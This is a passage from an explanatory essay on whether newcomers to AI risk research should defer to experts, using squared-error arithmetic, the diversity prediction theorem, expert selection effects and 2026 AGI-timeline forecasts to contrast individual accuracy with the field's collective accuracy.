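# Newcomers' deference on AI risk: individual accuracy and collective diversity

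## The question and the terms it needs

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The people who work on it disagree about how large the danger is, how soon it might arrive and what research would reduce it. Newcomers have to take a view on these questions years before they could hope to settle any of them alone. The quickest way to get a decent view is deference, which means adopting the view of someone who has studied the subject for longer. The Royal Society of London, created in 1660, chose a motto that means roughly "take no one's word for it", and John Locke denied that other people's opinions could amount to knowledge. Social epistemology, by contrast, is a branch of philosophy that starts from the observation that people constantly rely on each other to find out what is true, and asks how they can do this well.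 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts the field's history.

Ines, a hypothetical newcomer, finished a computer science degree last year and has spent three months reading about AI risk. She is applying for a research fellowship, and the application asks when she expects transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and which research direction she finds most promising. Based on her own reading of the trends, she expects transformative AI in about 2050. She leans weakly toward interpretability, which is research that tries to work out what is going on inside a trained model. She also knows the work of Walter, a respected researcher with fifteen years in the field, who has published an estimate of 2035 and is much more confident about interpretability than she is.

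Ines can write down Walter's answers or her own. Walter's are probably better. But if most of the other applicants also copy Walter, the forms will appear to show wide agreement when they mostly repeat his opinion.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry is this:

1. A newcomer who defers to people with more experience of AI risk will, on average, hold more accurate beliefs than one who relies on their own judgment.
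2. When many newcomers defer to the same few people, their errors become correlated: they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time.
3. For a given level of individual accuracy, correlated errors make the field's combined judgment worse.
4. So if the loss from correlation outweighs the gain in individual accuracy, the policy that is best for each newcomer is worse for the field.

The conclusion is consistent with the first premise. Each newcomer can be right to copy Walter for the sake of their own accuracy, and the field can still end up worse informed than if some of them had not. Whether it does depends on how large the effects are, which is why the fourth step begins with "if". It also depends on whether the field's "combined judgment" means the average of everyone's estimates, the view most people hold, or the mix of projects that people fund and work on. The average is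 the easiest to calculate with, and the mix of projects probably matters most in practice.

Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* presents a strong case for giving experts' testimony significant weight, but also describes how a society of habitual deferrers might do worse in the long run. In such a society, nobody challenges a mistaken consensus, and people who defer because they lack the relevant skills never develop them. Deference can also make majority opinion less reliable. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that a majority vote among people who are each better than chance becomes almost certainly right as the group grows, but it requires voters who are suitably independent of one another.

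Worsnip thinks it is debatable whether any of this gives Ines herself a reason not to defer. It would if she ought to believe whatever has the best consequences for knowledge, but many philosophers reject that and think she should follow her evidence, which includes Walter's opinion. Even on the consequence-based view, one applicant's refusal to defer changes very little. The problem resembles free-riding. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, notes that equals face the same temptation to skip the hard work of thinking an issue through and average everyone else's conclusions, which fails if everyone does it.

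### Three things people mean by deference

Deference is moving one's view toward another person's because that person holds it, rather than because of the reasons they give. If Ines accepts Walter's argument about the growth of computing power because he made it, she is deferring to him, but if she checks it as well as she can and finds it convincing, she is learning from him without deferring. People are bad at telling which they are doing. Emrik pointed out in a comment on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that a listener who hears a forecast along with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them, when the reasons only gave them an excuse to trust the speaker.

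Clarke wanted people to say whose view they had taken and how, and suggested phrases such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" (Ajeya Cotra wrote a well-known long report on when transformative AI might arrive). Another commenter, Aaron Mai, replied that "defer" was unclear because people used it for three different operations. These operations give different answers, as Ines's second question shows. Suppose the claim is that interpretability will produce a reliable test for deception in AI models within ten years. Ines thinks this is 60% likely and Walter thinks it is 80% likely.

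*Adopting his probability.* Ines moves to 80% and gives her own 60% no weight. Elga calls this complete deference. For example, if the local forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, so is his. He thinks complete deference is rarely justified. He would follow the forecaster on snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad, so his deference to her was never complete. He also thinks he should not be certain of his own ability to pick good advisers. And sometimes he has information that she lacks. If he has been secretly seeding the clouds and she puts rain at 5%, he should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

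*Moving toward it.* Ines settles somewhere between 60% and 80%. If she gives Walter's figure four fifths of the weight and her own one fifth, she arrives at 76%. This is partial deference, because her own judgment still counts.

She can also *treat Walter's opinion as one piece of evidence*, like a test result, and add it to what she already has. Mai describes a simple model in which she multiplies the odds. Her 60% is odds of 3 to 2, his 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the product is 6 to 1, or about 86%. She ends up more confident than either of them was. This makes sense if Walter would have started from even odds and reached his view from evidence separate from hers, since two separate bodies of evidence then point the same way. If she got her 60% from reading Walter's papers, the calculation counts his evidence twice.

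These operations can move Ines's estimate in opposite directions. If she had started at 95%, adopting Walter's figure would have lowered her estimate to 80%, while multiplying the odds would have raised it to nearly 99%. In the second case she uses Walter's opinion without deferring to him, since she moves away from his view. At the other extreme, some philosophers, among them Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski, hold that a layperson should set aside their own assessment entirely when there are experts to consult. The main objection, Worsnip reports, is that some testimony is too absurd to accept, as in the eggplant example, and a person needs some judgment of their own to notice.

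### Believing someone and following instructions

All three operations concern what to believe. People also say they are deferring when they do as someone asks, but that concerns how to act. Philosophers distinguish two corresponding kinds of authority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the judgment of a theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act.

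Suppose Ines gets the fellowship and Walter, her supervisor, asks her to spend the year on interpretability. She can do this wholeheartedly while thinking that AI control, the design of safeguards that would hold even against a model trying to evade them, is more promising. She accepts his authority over the project but keeps her own opinion. Large projects need this sort of arrangement, because nobody could get everyone on a team to agree on every important choice first.

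The premises above are about beliefs, so deferring to authority does not by itself affect them. It can affect them when people confuse working assumptions with beliefs. If a team plans on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive by 2032, a junior member who hears this every week can easily come to believe it. This change is hard to spot because a supervisor often does know more. Deferring to authority also directly affects the mix of projects. If every supervisor favours interpretability, the field will work on interpretability, whatever its junior members privately think.

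### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

Ines needs a term for the estimate she would have had without Walter. The usual one is *independent impression*, which means what a person would conclude from the evidence and arguments they have examined, leaving out what others believe. *Independent impression*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, traces the phrase to a conversation on the blog Overcoming Bias. A commenter there complained that no accepted word existed for the opinion each person held before factoring in everyone else's, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested this one. A person's *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after also taking other people's views into account.

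Ines's independent impression is 2050. *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) explains that such an impression can include other people's reasons, as long as it excludes the fact that they hold their view. So if Walter had given her an argument she found persuasive, her impression would have changed. His reputation cannot change her impression, but it can and should affect her all-things-considered view. If she gives his 2035 four fifths of the weight and her own 2050 one fifth, she gets 0.8 × 2035 + 0.2 × 2050 = 2038. Both 2050 and 2038 are honest answers for the form, but they answer different questions.

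The line between them is less clear than the numbers make it look. In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people separate impressions based on evidence they had verified themselves from beliefs that drew on other people's impressions. The economist Robin Hanson asked where a fact recently looked up in an encyclopedia belonged. Ines's estimate of 2050 rests on published figures for computing power that she has never checked. It is independent of Walter's opinion, which is what matters for the comparison with him, but it still depends on other people's work.

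### Squared error and independent errors

The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is squared error, the square of the distance between the estimate and the truth. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2040. Ines's estimate of 2050 is ten years late, for a squared error of 100. Walter's estimate of 2035 is five years early, for 25. Her combined estimate of 2038 is two years early, for 4. Squaring removes the sign, so early and late errors do not cancel out, and an error twice as large counts four times as much. The same measure works for probabilities, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. If the test for deception does arrive, Walter's 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and Ines's 60% has one of 0.16.

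A single outcome is weak evidence of who is the better judge. If the answer had been 2052, Ines would have scored 4 and Walter 289, and the combined estimate would also have done badly. The better judge is the one with the lower average score over many comparable questions. Suppose that average is 100 for people with Ines's experience and 25 for people with Walter's. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic, and premise 1 is the claim that the real ones differ in the same direction.

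Two people's errors, meaning the differences between their estimates and the truth, are independent if knowing one error does not help predict the other. Their estimates can still be similar, because two good judges will often both be close to the truth.

It matters because independent errors partly cancel. Let Ines's error be *a* and let a second newcomer, Jonas, have error *b*. The average of their two estimates has error (*a* + *b*)/2, and the square of that is

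(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*)/4.

On average *a*² and *b*² are each 100. If the errors are independent, and neither newcomer leans early or late overall, the product *ab* averages zero. The mean squared error of the pair's average is then 200/4 = 50, half of either newcomer's alone. If Ines and Jonas had both copied Walter, *a* and *b* would be equal, so their errors would not cancel and the pair's mean squared error would be 25, the same as Walter's.

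For two people, then, copying is better even for the group, with an error of 25 against 50. But each further independent newcomer lowers the group's error again, while each further copy of Walter leaves it at 25. People can also lose independence without copying. If Ines and Jonas never defer to anyone but learned the subject from the same reading list, *ab* will still tend to be positive.

### Why AI risk makes this hard

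The figures of 100 and 25 were essential there, but nobody can measure them for AI risk. A weather forecaster issues a forecast every day, and anyone can check it. Transformative AI will arrive at most once and has not arrived yet. The catastrophes that people in the field worry about have not happened either, and the worst of them would leave nobody alive to check the predictions. Worsnip, drawing on Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen, describes the general difficulty. To check whether an expert has a reliable record, a layperson needs some way of knowing the truth that does not depend on the expert, and a layperson who had that would have much less need of the expert. Elga separates the question of how good an adviser is from the question of what to do with the advice once that is known, and answers only the second. He calls the first a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter".

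The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports an attempt to judge people on nearer questions instead. In 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including specialists in the relevant risks and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by the time of the report. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so the better short-run forecasters were about as worried as the rest. Specialists and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on one question in the tournament, with specialists giving an 8.6% chance and superforecasters a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by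 2025, which it did. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

This evidence is thin. Ines has less reason than she would like for believing that Walter's average error is a quarter of hers, but she has no reason to believe that hers is smaller. According to Worsnip, Huemer thinks that when experts disagree, laypeople should be even more doubtful of their own ability to work out the answer, and should suspend judgment. That advice is hard for Ines to follow, because she has to choose a project either way.

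## Why deferring makes one newcomer more accurate

Ines has to write something on the form. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) is one of the bluntest arguments for writing down the experts' answer. Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, claimed that on almost any question a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally capable person. His rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, he would have little confidence in any answer. He calls this epistemic modesty, and his main defence of it is that modest people will make smaller errors on average.

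### Two equals and an oak tree

Lewis starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about one tree and still disagree. Adam's credence (his degree of confidence) that it is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows only these figures, and that the two are equally reliable, should have a credence of 0.6.

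If the tree is an oak, Adam's squared error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the outsider's is 0.16. If it is not an oak, Adam's is 0.64 and Beatrice's is 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the outsider's is 0.36. The outsider's error is 0.04 below their average in both cases. Adam would do better on some trees by sticking to his own figure, but he cannot tell which ones, so over many trees he does worse by sticking to it.

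Lewis argues that Adam's 0.8 already takes into account the leaves, which he can see and the outsider cannot, because a credence summarizes everything a person thinks bears on the question. If Adam moves to 0.6 and then back up to 0.7 because the leaves still look right to him, he counts his own evidence twice. If he ignores Beatrice's figure, he discards her evidence and reasoning.

When Adam and Beatrice are estimating a quantity, such as a date, we can calculate how much accuracy this hybrid loses. If each has an average squared error of 9 and their errors are independent, the midpoint of their estimates has an average squared error of 9/4 + 9/4 = 4.5. If Adam instead gives his own estimate a weight of 0.7 and hers 0.3, he gets 0.49 × 9 + 0.09 × 9 = 5.22. That is much better than the 9 he would get alone, but worse than the midpoint's 4.5.

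The midpoint is not always the best way to combine probabilities. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should still meet in the middle if they can share their credences but not their reasons. That is doubtful if they have looked at different parts of the tree. If both started from even odds, multiplying their odds would give 8 to 3, or a probability of about 0.73. Even then, neither has grounds for giving their own figure extra weight just because it is theirs.

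### Trusting oneself and trusting others

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski reaches a similar conclusion without calculating errors. She points out that nobody can check whether their own faculties are reliable without using those same faculties, as when they check a memory against what they see. People trust themselves anyway, because they could not lead a normal life otherwise. By using their faculties, they discover that other people have the same ones. Zagzebski (2013) therefore argues in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* that anyone who trusts herself is committed to trusting others who are equally well placed and equally careful. If she refuses, she must be favouring her own faculties just because they are hers, which means she cares more about them than about the truth.

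In her review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*, the 2012 book that sets out the argument at length, Baril mainly criticises its account of rationality as resolving inner conflict, but she also doubts that reasons to trust oneself extend to others. If someone offers you a cupcake for trusting yourself, the offer gives you a reason to trust yourself but none to trust Joe, even if his faculties are exactly like yours. Zagzebski holds that people should trust themselves because relying on their faculties while doubting them would put them in conflict with themselves. Baril objects that avoiding this conflict, like getting the cupcake, is a reason to trust yourself but not Joe.

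The objection seems right about an argument that rests on inner harmony alone. It matters less to Ines, who has ordinary evidence that her judgment is fairly good, such as exam results and past predictions. The same kind of evidence gives her reason to trust anyone who has done as well.

Zagzebski's argument also gives Ines too little guidance, because Walter is not her equal. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the view mentioned earlier, that a layperson's own assessment should drop out when someone else is more likely to reach the truth. She calls this pre-emption, meaning that the authority's belief replaces the person's other reasons instead of being weighed with them. On this view, Ines should give Walter's belief all the weight.

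### The best weight on an expert

Minimising squared error supports a weight just short of that. Suppose an expert source typically misses by one unit and a newcomer's own estimate by three, so their average squared errors are 1 and 9. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that neither is too high or too low on average.

The newcomer gives the expert's estimate a weight *w* and her own the remaining 1 − *w*. If the expert's error is *e* and hers is *n*, the error of the combination is *we* + (1 − *w*)*n*, and its square is

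*w*²*e*² + (1 − *w*)²*n*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*en*.

On average *e*² is 1 and *n*² is 9, and *en* averages zero because the errors are independent. That leaves

*w*² + 9(1 − *w*)².

The slope of the newcomer's error is 2*w* − 18(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. At that weight the error is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Deferring almost completely cuts her error from 9 to 0.90, slightly below the expert's, because her own estimate, though poor, contains a little information that the expert lacks. Any weight on the expert between 0.8 and 1 beats the expert alone. An even split gives an error of 2.5, much worse than copying the expert, and is best only when the two errors are equal. The best weight on the expert is the newcomer's error divided by the sum of the two errors. For the errors of 100 and 25 in the previous section, this is 0.8, the four fifths that Ines gave to Walter. The effect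 of the newcomer's deference on the field's average needs a separate calculation.

Pre-emption means giving the expert a weight of 1. The error is then 1, which in this example is 0.10 more than the best weight gives. Lewis compares the newcomer's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, and says that once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing. The newcomer adds nothing at all if she learned everything she knows from the expert's papers and added mistakes of her own, so that her error is his error plus some unrelated noise. Then *en* averages 1 instead of zero, and the error of the combination becomes 1 + 8(1 − *w*)². The best weight is now 1, and anything she contributes makes the estimate worse. Ines, after three months of reading mostly what people like Walter have written, is probably somewhere between the two cases. Her exact position hardly matters,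 because a weight of 0.9 gives an error of 0.90 in the first case and 1.08 in the second.

### Excuses for an exception

People often accept the case for deferring in general but exempt themselves. Lewis discusses the usual grounds for exempting oneself, most of which apply to a newcomer to AI risk.

Newcomers may trust their own judgment because they have studied the subject. Someone who reads macroeconomics for several months may feel entitled to side with one school, but an outsider surveying a field of divided economists would barely change his estimate on hearing that one more lightly trained person had picked a side. Newcomers may also think they have found a knock-down argument. Introductory economics courses teach that a minimum wage must cost jobs, yet a poll of 38 economic experts found them fairly evenly divided on the question. Those experts had all taken the introductory course,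 so they presumably know something the student does not. If Ines finds an objection to Walter's forecast in her third month, Walter has probably heard it.

She might instead have new evidence. Lewis advises people in that position to publish it and see whether the experts change their views. If they do, the evidence was as strong as it seemed, and if their views barely change, it probably was not. When someone complains that the experts are biased, he asks, "How are you better?" Amateurs can have the same ideological biases as professionals while knowing less.

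Lewis accepts that lone dissenters are sometimes right, and that a person who waits for the experts to change their minds will be late when the experts are wrong. But he thinks mistaken mavericks outnumber vindicated ones. His impression is that even the best contrarians he can think of are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. Someone with different contrarians in mind could dispute this. He does want people to keep investigating ideas they think are probably wrong, which they can do without changing their beliefs.

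### Finding the experts

All of this assumes that the newcomer knows who the experts are. Lewis concedes that nobody can work that out from nothing, and his own example shows how hard it can be. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would mostly have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was not coming, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. To pick the physicists, a newcomer had to see that the question was about physics, which already takes some understanding of the answer.

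Carl Shulman's main point in reply to Lewis was that deciding who counts as a peer or a superior on a particular question takes a lot of knowledge, and often requires examining the arguments themselves. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the parts of the wave function that nobody observes are as real as the part we see. In a headcount, physicists are split among many interpretations. On closer inspection, several of these amount to many-worlds under another name, while others leave open whether the unobserved parts exist. Physicists therefore disagree less than the headcount suggests, which nobody could have discovered by deferring.

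Shulman was not defending mavericks in general, and he thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of epistemic modesty, had been too quick to assume that institutions were getting things wrong. His point matters more for AI risk than for quantum mechanics, where everyone at least agrees that the experts are physicists. Ines could defer to machine learning researchers, who know how the systems work, or to safety researchers, who have thought longest about how those systems might go wrong. She could also ask economists who study automation, or forecasters with good records on other subjects. To choose among them, she needs a view on what kind of question AI risk is.

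### Experts who joined because they believed

If she chooses the people who have studied the risk longest, she will hear from few who think it imaginary, because such people seldom spend a career on it. *The paradox of expert opinion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues more generally that the best-informed people on a question are often those drawn to it by an early belief in one answer. For example, in a survey of philosophers, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. Philosophers of religion know the arguments best, but many of them believed in God before studying those arguments.

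Even if everyone is rational, people who happen to see evidence for AI risk early on are more likely to join the field. One commenter objected that perfectly rational researchers who knew this about each other would end up agreeing anyway. That is true in theory, but they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones.

The post describes a second distortion, in how outsiders pick advisers. Outsiders cannot see expertise directly, so they go by citations, confidence and a professional manner. These signs reflect real knowledge plus some error, and the person who scores highest on them probably has a lot of both, so that person is usually somewhat less expert than they seem.

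Selection can greatly increase the experts' error in the worked example. Suppose first impressions of how dangerous AI is scatter around the truth in a bell curve, with an average squared error of 9, and only the most worried two fifths of people go on to study it. They start out overestimating the danger by about 2.9 units on average. Suppose years of study then reduce the scatter among them to a squared error of 1 but leave the shared overestimate unchanged. Their close agreement makes their error look like 1, but it is actually 1 plus the square of 2.9, or roughly 9. The case is extreme, since study should also reduce the overestimate.

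A newcomer who gives a weight of 0.9 to a source no better than herself has an error of 0.81 × 9 + 0.01 × 9 = 7.38. The best weight is one half, which would reduce her error to 4.5. The table shows her error at several weights.

| Weight on the source | Newcomer's error if the source's error is 1 | Newcomer's error if the source's error is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
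| 0.64 | 1.58 | 4.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 7.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

A newcomer who gives a weight of 0.9 to a source no more accurate than she is loses most of the possible gain, but her error still falls from 9 to 7.38. With independent errors, that weight leaves her worse off than relying on herself only if the source's error is above 11. If she thinks the source is equally likely to have an error of 1 or 9, she should treat it as having an error of 5 and give it a weight of 9/14, or about 0.64. Her error then averages 3.2, against 4.1 at a weight of 0.9.

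Ines is applying for a fellowship on AI risk, so she has probably passed through the same filter as Walter. If both overestimate the danger for the same reason, her estimate corrects his much less than the table implies.

She also can't avoid selection by asking people outside the field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the concepts that safety researchers use. This result fits two explanations. These experts may be unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may have found the basic idea so implausible that they never read further, in which case their lack of interest is a kind of judgment on the idea.

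### Deferring to one's own group

As soon as Ines joins, she will be tempted to trust the people around her more than everyone else because they have thought about the question more. The economist Philip Trammell has examined this temptation in effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the early AI risk field. For years he assumed that its members should defer to each other no more than to anybody else, but he came to think this was too strict.

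Trammell thinks it is too easy to defend trusting the group by saying that outsiders have not engaged with the arguments. He draws on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly and know this about each other cannot openly disagree. If a sceptic only lacked information, learning that a well-informed person was worried would be enough to change his mind. So when Mark Zuckerberg is not worried despite knowing that Yudkowsky has spent decades on AI risk, his scepticism is evidence too. Similarly, scholars of Sikhism know the arguments for it better than anyone, but few outsiders think this settles whether it is true.

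According to Trammell, knowing how the group came to its view can justify extra trust. In his example, half the population are sceptics, who start by giving some claim a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. One person does research that has a 1 in 10 chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a 1 in 10 chance of justifying an equal decrease, and an 8 in 10 chance of showing nothing. Afterwards she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. An outsider cannot tell whether she is a sceptic whose research justified an increase or an enthusiast whose research showed nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so he raises his own probability by only a ninth of 1/6, which is 1/54. Someone who knows that she started as a sceptic can raise his by the full 1/6.

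Ines should therefore ask what Walter believed before he studied AI risk. If he began as a doubter and changed his mind, his 2035 forecast deserves more weight than if he had expected transformative AI in the 2030s since he was a teenager. Trammell applies this test to his own movement. He thinks its members worry less than most people about climate change causing human extinction because they looked into it, but he is less sure that this explains their belief that AI could cause explosive economic growth. The arguments for that belief are public and investors have good reason to read them, so inside knowledge cannot explain the whole gap between believers and everyone else.

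Newcomers will struggle to use the test because they have not watched anyone's views develop. Trammell says it may take years of close contact to judge how good a group is at finding things out. He also thinks people should be more suspicious of themselves if they end up agreeing with their own group on most controversial questions.

### Two sets of forecasts from 2026

Recent forecasts show how much depends on the choice of source. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes regular estimates of when AI will be able to take over software engineering. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for what it calls an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just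 Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In their next update, the project's forecasters shortened their timelines slightly further and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. Someone who held both of the experts' median answers would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, half of 80%.

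These forecasts are about different events. An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could get by without human programmers while AI was still worse than a good barrister or headteacher, so mid-2028 and 2050 could both be right. Much of the gap may still reflect real disagreement about how soon AGI would follow an automated coder.

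Now suppose Ines overlooks the definitions and treats each figure as an answer to the fellowship's question. If she puts a weight of 0.9 on Kokotajlo's figure and 0.1 on her own estimate of 2050, she writes 2031. If she puts the same 0.9 on the panel's experts instead, she writes 2050. Switching sources therefore changes her answer by nineteen years, while raising the weight on Kokotajlo from 0.9 to 1 would change it by about two.

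Each source selects its forecasters differently. People who expect AGI in the 2050s are unlikely to set up an organisation that revises its forecasts every quarter. Some public forecasting sites also attract a particular group. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers charity, suggests that forecasters on one such site, Metaculus, are unusually interested in AI. The institute's panel covers a wider range of people, including economists and policy researchers, many of whom have presumably spent less time on the question. A wide range of participants did not prevent the institute's 2022 tournament from getting its Mathematical Olympiad forecast wrong.

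Forecasts also change quickly. Of the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only one moved his forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If Ines had copied the same person in December and again in April, her two answers might have been more than a year apart.

If she cannot tell whether Kokotajlo or the panel is more accurate, under the rule for equals she would average their dates and write 2039. But the two dates are for different events, so their average isn't a forecast of either one. She would first have to find out when each of them expects transformative AI as the form defines it.

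## How shared deference makes the field's errors correlated

Suppose Ines finds a source that answers the form's question and gives its answer a weight of 0.9. That makes her more accurate, and every other applicant can reason the same way. Many of them will choose the same source, so the average answer a funder acts on will be very close to one expert's view. Whether the funder would do better with less deferential applicants depends on how the error of an average relates to the individual errors.

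### The error of an average

For any set of estimates of a number, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus their variance. Variance measures disagreement as the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in the 1990s in work on combining neural networks, and the social scientist Scott Page later popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem.

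The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be one person's estimate, *m* the group's average and *T* the truth. The person's error is

*x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*),

and its square is

(*x* − *m*)² + (*m* − *T*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *T*).

Averaging this over the group turns the first term into the variance. The second term is the crowd's squared error, which is the same for everybody. The third disappears, because *m* − *T* is also the same for everybody and the distances *x* − *m* add up to zero. So the average individual squared error is the variance plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

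To check the identity, suppose again that transformative AI arrives in 2040. Walter said 2035, Ines said 2050, and Jonas, the other newcomer, said 2041. Their squared errors are 25, 100 and 1, an average of 42. Their average estimate is 2042, and their estimates are 7, 8 and 1 years away from it, so the variance is (49 + 64 + 1)/3 = 38. The identity gives the crowd a squared error of 42 − 38 = 4, which is correct because 2042 is two years late.

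The identity holds whether or not the estimates are independent, and it implies that the crowd's error is never larger than the average individual error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that it guarantees nothing more, so the crowd need not beat most of its members. If two people's estimates are exactly right and a third person's is 30 years late, the average is 10 years late, which is worse than two of the three estimates.

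### Why diversity is not free

The crowd's squared error is the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate, because the average error and the variance move together. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) accuses Page himself of concluding that it does. If Jonas changes his estimate from 2041 to 2080, the variance rises from 38 to 350, but the average individual squared error rises from 42 to 575. The crowd's estimate becomes 2055, and its squared error rises from 4 to 225.

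The crowd's squared error cannot be negative, so the average squared error of its members is always at least as large as the variance of their estimates. A group whose members disagree widely must therefore include people whose estimates are far from the truth. Diversity helps if it doesn't reduce individual accuracy, for instance when two people are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

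Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether groups with more varied guesses are more accurate. They asked 105 students how many candies were in a jar, then drew 10,000 random subgroups of each of several sizes from the answers. Subgroups with more varied guesses were no more accurate, and the correlations between variety and error were all between −0.005 and 0.07. This is a modest test, since all the subgroups came from one set of guesses about one jar. But if variety alone improved a crowd's accuracy, the correlation should have been strongly negative.

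The identity is more useful for seeing what happens when people influence each other. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies it before and after they do. Subtracting one from the other shows that the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance. Suppose Walter, Ines and Jonas talk and all settle on 2042. Their average individual error falls from 42 to 4 and the variance falls from 38 to zero, while the crowd's error stays at 4. They have become much more accurate on average, but the funder who was going to average their answers gets a result no more accurate than before.

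### Twenty newcomers and one expert

When newcomers defer to an expert, their estimates move closer together, but their average also moves and can become less accurate. Suppose the expert from the previous section has an average squared error of 1, and twenty newcomers' own estimates each have an average squared error of 9. All the errors are independent, and nobody tends to guess too high or too low. Each newcomer gives the expert's estimate a weight of *w*, and the field acts on the plain average of the twenty results.

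Averaging does not change the expert's contribution, because everyone has copied the same error *e*. It does shrink the newcomers' own errors, which partly cancel. The average of twenty independent errors has a mean square of 9/20, or 0.45. So the squared error of the field's average is

*w*² + 9(1 − *w*)²/20.

The table compares it with each newcomer's error, which is *w*² + 9(1 − *w*)². The variance is the difference between the two.

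| Weight on the expert | Each newcomer's error | Error of the field's average | Variance among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| 0.31 | 4.38 | 0.31 | 4.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.36 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each newcomer's error is lowest at a deference level of 0.9. The field's error is lowest at about 0.31, where it is well under half of the 0.81 it has when everyone defers at 0.9. But at 0.31 each newcomer's own error is 4.38, nearly five times what it is at 0.9.

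With no deference, the field's error is 0.45, less than half the expert's, because nine independent newcomers are together as accurate as the expert and the field has twenty. Giving the expert any weight up to about 0.62 reduces the field's error further, though, so ignoring experts entirely would also be a mistake.

With fewer than eleven newcomers, the field would do better if everyone used a weight of 0.9 than if everyone used zero. With *n* newcomers, the best weight for the field is 9/(*n* + 9), which is 0.9 for one person, 0.31 for twenty and 0.08 for a hundred. The individual's best weight stays at 0.9, so the gap between the two widens as the field grows.

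The deferential newcomers also look much more reliable to the funder than they are. At a weight of 0.9 their answers differ very little, with a variance of about 0.09. If she treated them as twenty independent estimates, she would divide that variance by twenty and expect the average to have a squared error of 0.0045. The actual squared error is 0.81, about 180 times as large. With no deference, the same calculation would correctly give her 0.45. People often take agreement as a sign of accuracy, and *How wise is the crowd* (2025) discusses when this is justified. The inference works if the estimates are independent and unbiased, but deference removes the independence.

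### How many judgments twenty people are worth

The effective number of independent judgments measures how much a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. It is the number of independent estimates that would be as informative as the group's correlated ones.

To calculate it, write *s* for each person's average squared error and *r* for the correlation between two people's errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical, and the product of two people's errors averages *rs*. The square of the average of *n* errors contains *n* squares and *n*(*n* − 1) products of pairs, all divided by *n*². On average that comes to

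*s* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

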